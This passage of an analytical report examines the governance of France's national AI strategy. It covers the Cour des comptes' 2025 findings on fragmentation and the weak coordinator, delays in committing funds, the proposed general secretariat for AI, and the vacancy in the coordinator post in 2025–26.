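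The second ranking is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Ranking, published in November 2024. In its February 2025 dossier, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle also cites France's third place in this ranking for 2023. France was sixth overall. The Cour specifies that the third place covers research, training and infrastructure, where France had been fifth in 2021. Most phase 2 schemes had barely started in 2023, so if the strategy contributed to this rise from fifth to third, it did so mainly through phase 1.

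A country's rank also depends on what other countries do and on how the compilers weight their indicators. France could improve its research and still fall, or rise because a competitor did worse. In 2024 the government nevertheless chose both rankings as an official indicator for phase 2, aiming for France to rank first in the European Union by 2030.

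## Was the policy too fragmented and its coordinator too weak?

In November 2025, the Cour des comptes in effect concluded that the policy was too fragmented and its coordinator too weak. It counted more than twenty bodies with a direct role in phase 1 and found that the official coordinating them had little more than a single deputy. The evidence supports these conclusions. The Cour's proposal to create a general secretariat for AI under the Prime Minister is harder to judge, because some of the delays came from France 2030 as a whole and one of the weakest results came from the coordinator's own ministry. The government doesn't seem to have adopted the proposal.

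### How the State takes a decision

In phase 1, the State did not always spell out what each body was responsible for. The coordinator shared general coordination with the SGPI and the coordinators of neighbouring strategies. Inria led on research, the armed forces ministry on defence, the State's digital directorate on public services, and the DGE on the economy. The research funding agency and Bpifrance ran the calls for projects and paid the winners. Some bodies had more than one role. Inria, for example, both led the strategy's research and carried out some of it, and at first it also ran the Paris 3IA institute.

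The first coordinator worked in the digital directorate of the Prime Minister's services from February 2018 to November 2019. In March 2020 the government moved the post to the DGE, a directorate of the economy ministry, because the strategy's industrial side was becoming more important. From there, the coordinator had to bring together the ministries on the steering committee, which initially numbered nine. AI did not appear in a minister's title until September 2024. That junior minister reported to the minister for higher education and research until the government moved her to the economy ministry three months later.

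In phase 2, a project went through these steps:

1. The coordinator chaired two monthly committees, one of which worked out the administrations' position on the project.
2. A third monthly committee, which oversees all of France 2030's digital spending, examined it.
3. If the project was approved, the SGPI signed a formal investment decision.
4. Above €15 million, the project also needed the approval of France 2030's executive committee, made up of the heads of the ministry directorates concerned, and then of the Prime Minister. The Cour says this step takes several months.

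For the schemes it runs, the research funding agency also organises the competition, sets up an international jury and proposes a list of winners to the Prime Minister.

The €15 million rule may not explain the slow start of phase 2. It applied to every IA Cluster, since the smallest received €20 million, but the Cour's dates for the research and generative AI schemes suggest that small schemes waited about as long as large ones.

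| Scheme | Budget, €m | Announced | First commitment | Wait, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA Clusters | 360 | Nov 2021 | Nov 2024 | 36 |
| Skills and jobs of the future (AI part) | 200 | Dec 2021 | June 2022 | 6 |
| AI research programme | 73 | Nov 2021 | Oct 2023 | 23 |
| Shared resources for generative AI | 58 | June 2023 | June 2024 | 12 |
| Extension of Jean Zay | 40 | June 2023 | Dec 2023 | 6 |
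| Support engineers for Jean Zay | 10 | June 2023 | Dec 2024 | 18 |
| Scikit-learn and related software | 7.9 | Nov 2021 | Feb 2024 | 27 |
| Early funding for research spin-offs | 7 | Nov 2021 | Feb 2023 | 15 |
| European centre for language technology | 1.2 | Feb 2024 | March 2025 | 13 |

The four schemes with budgets under €15 million waited 18 months on average, and the five larger ones waited 17. This is a rough test because a scheme's total budget doesn't show the size of each decision. The skills scheme, for instance, divides its money among many projects. Still, committing €7.9 million for software that already existed took more than two years, so the extra approval can't be the main cause of the delays.

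The Cour blames delays on the complexity of France 2030 as a whole and on officials, who often waited for ministers to confirm a scheme at an annual event such as VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. Waiting for such an event would delay a small grant as much as a large one.

Coordination did work in some cases. The coordinator's team and the managers of the State's electronics strategy jointly designed the call for embedded AI projects, so that it took account of the chips such systems need. The coordinator also worked with the cloud computing strategy on funding for Jean Zay and Alice Recoque. The coordinator's place in the DGE probably helped, because the DGE runs the AI, electronics and cloud strategies.

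### Calls for projects and scattered research

The State distributed much of the research money through successive calls for projects. In each call, it sets a theme and a budget, universities and companies put together bids, and a jury ranks them. The winners receive money for a few years and must then find another call, which may have different rules. The Cour warns that this can scatter research across short-lived projects and leave no centre large enough to plan for the long term. It can also lead universities to shape their plans around the money available.

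The jury that chose the 3IA institutes in 2019 looked more at the merits of each project than at the underlying strength of the institution. The Cour suggests that a private investment fund would have looked at the institution. Paris-Saclay was not chosen, but the State made it an IA Cluster about five years later. The chosen institutes signed their agreements in the summer of 2020 and did not really start until 2021, by which time some of the research directions in their bids risked being out of date.

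The IA Clusters were partly a response to this. They gave all nine centres the same status. Four are in the Paris region and share €200 million of the €360 million. Each centre has its own specialities, such as aeronautics in Toulouse and cybersecurity in Rennes, but five list health among theirs. Some overlap is reasonable in a field that large, and competition between centres can be useful. The Cour thinks the centres will complement one another only if someone steers them well, and it found that the coordinator, the research funding agency and Inria still had trouble dividing up the work and sharing information. It was still unclear how much say Inria would have in monitoring and evaluating the clusters.

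Calls for projects suit teaching particularly badly, because courses need permanent lecturers and the money is temporary. The Cour also sees a high risk of scattered effort in the skills scheme. The scheme paid for studies of which sectors lacked AI skills, and the first results showed large needs almost everywhere. The Cour concludes that the State should expand training broadly and put less effort into choosing sectors or regions.

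Fragmentation extends beyond central government. Several regions have written their own AI plans, but no formal arrangement links these to the national strategy or to each other. The Cour also warns that a national strategy can become fragmented if the State seeks European co-funding without a plan.

The Cour would prefer that the State manage projects directly and that the research funding agency gradually return to open competitions in which researchers choose the subject. This would reduce the number of small schemes but make the State's choice of priorities more important. The scientists the State consulted in 2021 had overlooked generative AI, and a large directed programme based on their advice could have done the same. The Cour describes fragmentation mainly as a risk and does not measure how much research the calls duplicated or cut short, but it has firmer evidence on temporary jobs.

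### What the coordinator could change

The best argument against the view that the coordinator was too weak is the appointment of Guillaume Avrin to the role, which the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche (2023) announced on 26 January 2023. Avrin, an engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, had run the AI department of the national metrology and testing laboratory. Two ministers and the head of the SGPI made the announcement together, a sign of how many people the coordinator had to satisfy.

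Generative AI became the strategy's fourth priority within months of ChatGPT's release. The Cour des comptes praises the coordination team, which had almost no staff, for reacting so quickly. A larger body with more committees might have been slower.

The coordinator could change the strategy's direction but had much less control over the money; the SGPI signed the investment decisions. It still took a year for the shared generative AI resources to receive their first funding commitment. ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin steps down as national AI coordinator and joins Arlequin AI* credits Avrin with leading the mobilisation of over €1.5 billion of public investment. That is roughly what the government announced for phase 2 in 2021, but well above the €830 million it had committed by mid-2025.

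The coordinator also had little influence beyond France 2030. The plan's rules do not cover the modernisation of public services, and AI in public services was not a priority in any other budget, so the strategy gave this area nothing from 2023. Other ministries run most education and training, and the coordinator, an official in the economy ministry, could not make them change their courses.

The coordinator's position helps to explain the weak results in public services and training much better than the weak adoption by companies. The DGE is responsible for adoption by companies, yet this priority received only 1% of the phase 2 budget, after officials decided that investing in AI suppliers would do more good. A more senior coordinator might have made the same choice.

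### The seven recommendations of 2023

The verdicts that the Cour gave in 2025 on its seven recommendations of April 2023 also show where the State could get things done.

| Recommendation of 2023 | Addressed to | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| One budget document for AI policy | Economy ministry | Partly |
| Clearer roles and funding for the centres of excellence | Higher education ministry, SGPI | Yes |
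| Shared objectives and indicators | Economy ministry, SGPI | Yes |
| A scientific and steering committee at Inria | Higher education ministry, Inria | Yes |
| A single, up-to-date map of AI courses | Higher education ministry | Partly |
| A forecast of the teachers and researchers with AI training the country needs | Higher education ministry | No |
| A charter on the environmental impact of AI research | SGPI, higher education ministry | Yes |

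The Cour marked some of these generously. It had asked for an environmental charter and a catalogue of good practice, but accepted the inclusion of an environmental assessment in each phase 2 scheme instead. The four indicators adopted in 2024 are updated only once a year, which the Cour itself says limits their use in day-to-day management. France still has several maps of AI courses, based on different criteria.

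The SGPI or Inria shared responsibility for all four recommendations that the administrations carried out. Each of the other three was addressed to a single ministry. Seven cases are too few to prove much, and the forecast of teachers may have been the hardest task. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. The State made more progress where a body with money or a clear mandate for AI was involved than where a ministry had to fit AI in among its other duties.

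### The case for a general secretariat

The Cour recommended that the government replace the coordinator with a general secretariat for AI by the end of 2025. It argued that AI now affects most public policies, so the State can no longer treat it as one of the roughly twenty technology strategies in France 2030. The secretariat would report directly to the Prime Minister and be responsible for all AI policy, including chips, energy, data and regulation. It would control the interministerial budget for AI and have authority over the bodies that carry out the policy. Several ministries would staff it by transferring existing posts.

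The Cour's proposed reform would clarify who is in charge but keep most of the existing bodies. Inria would be responsible for training, research and innovation, the DGE for companies, and two interministerial directorates for modernising the administration. Each ministry would have its own AI coordinator. The national council for AI and digital technology, a new advisory body, would work alongside the secretariat, with separate groups for users, developers, evaluators and people studying AI's effects on society. The Cour also proposed an annual conference with local authorities.

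The proposal would address the coordinator's main weakness. An official with the Prime Minister's backing and a budget could press the higher education ministry for its missing forecast, or pay for AI projects in public services that France 2030 excludes. With enough staff, the secretariat could also keep a full account of what the State spends on AI, which nobody has done yet.

The first coordinator already worked in the Prime Minister's services, and the government moved the post because it wanted closer links with industry. He lacked the budget and authority that the Cour proposes, so his experience is not a fair test of its plan. But it suggests that being close to the Prime Minister is not enough, and that moving the post back could weaken the links with the electronics and cloud strategies.

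The budget is probably the most important part of the proposal, because if the money stayed in France 2030, the secretariat would still have to wait for the same committees, signatures and political events. The Cour recognises that some of these problems go beyond the AI strategy, and separately recommends shorter deadlines and more flexible France 2030 rules. These could speed up the existing schemes even if no secretariat were created. A secretariat would have more authority, but without those changes it might not pay anyone sooner.

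The Cour notes that neither the French government nor the OECD has recently made a thorough comparison of national AI policies. Without one, it is hard to say whether countries with a strong central AI office do better.

### An empty post in 2025 and 2026

Avrin left in the summer of 2025. ActuIA dates the end of his term to June, while the deputy Valentin gives July in his written question of 14 July 2026. According to Valentin, nobody steered the strategy for eight months, until a successor he does not name arrived in March 2026.

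Valentin attributes this finding to the Cour's November 2025 report. The report cannot be the source for all of it, because the Cour approved the text on 6 October 2025, five months before the successor reportedly arrived. Avrin's departure is well established, but the length of the vacancy rests on Valentin's account.

The strategy still had some direction in 2025. The government launched "Osez l'IA" in July and awarded the partnerships for generative AI that summer, and the SGPI, Inria and the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE) all remained in place. But when a new minister for AI took office in the autumn, the two monthly committees had lost their regular chair, and the minister inherited hardly any team. In April 2025, the DGE's *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) advertised the deputy coordinator's post as vacant, with applications open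 until the end of May. Depending on how quickly the DGE filled it, both of the team's main posts may have been empty at once.

The vacancy came at a bad time, when the government should have been preparing the new strategy that the Cour had asked it to adopt by the AI summit of February 2026. At an Assemblée nationale hearing in January, the minister for AI described digital technology and AI as *régaliens*, a word for core powers of the State such as defence and justice. If Valentin's dates are right, the State had no AI coordinator at the time. The government may have left the post empty while it considered the Cour's proposal, though it could easily have appointed a temporary coordinator. The vacancy is a stronger argument for giving the coordinator a proper team than for moving the post to the Prime Minister's services, since a two-person office would be just as fragile there.

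The government almost certainly did not create the secretariat by the Cour's deadline. The Cour wanted the secretariat to replace the coordinator, but according to Valentin, a new coordinator arrived three months after the deadline. Later announcements also suggest continuity. In June 2026, Prime Minister Lecornu himself announced AI tools for public employees and health insurance users, as well as a public data platform. According to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026), the additional €655 million for AI was again to come through France 2030.

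The DGE and the SGPI were also still working together on AI for companies that summer. The Direction générale des Entreprises' *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2026) invited French and European suppliers to join a catalogue of AI tools for small and mid-sized firms. This is weaker evidence, because the Cour's plan would also have left the DGE responsible for companies.

Valentin asked the minister which decisions the vacancy had delayed and how the government would maintain coordination if the post became vacant again. The minister had not answered by 21 July 2026, a week after the question was published.
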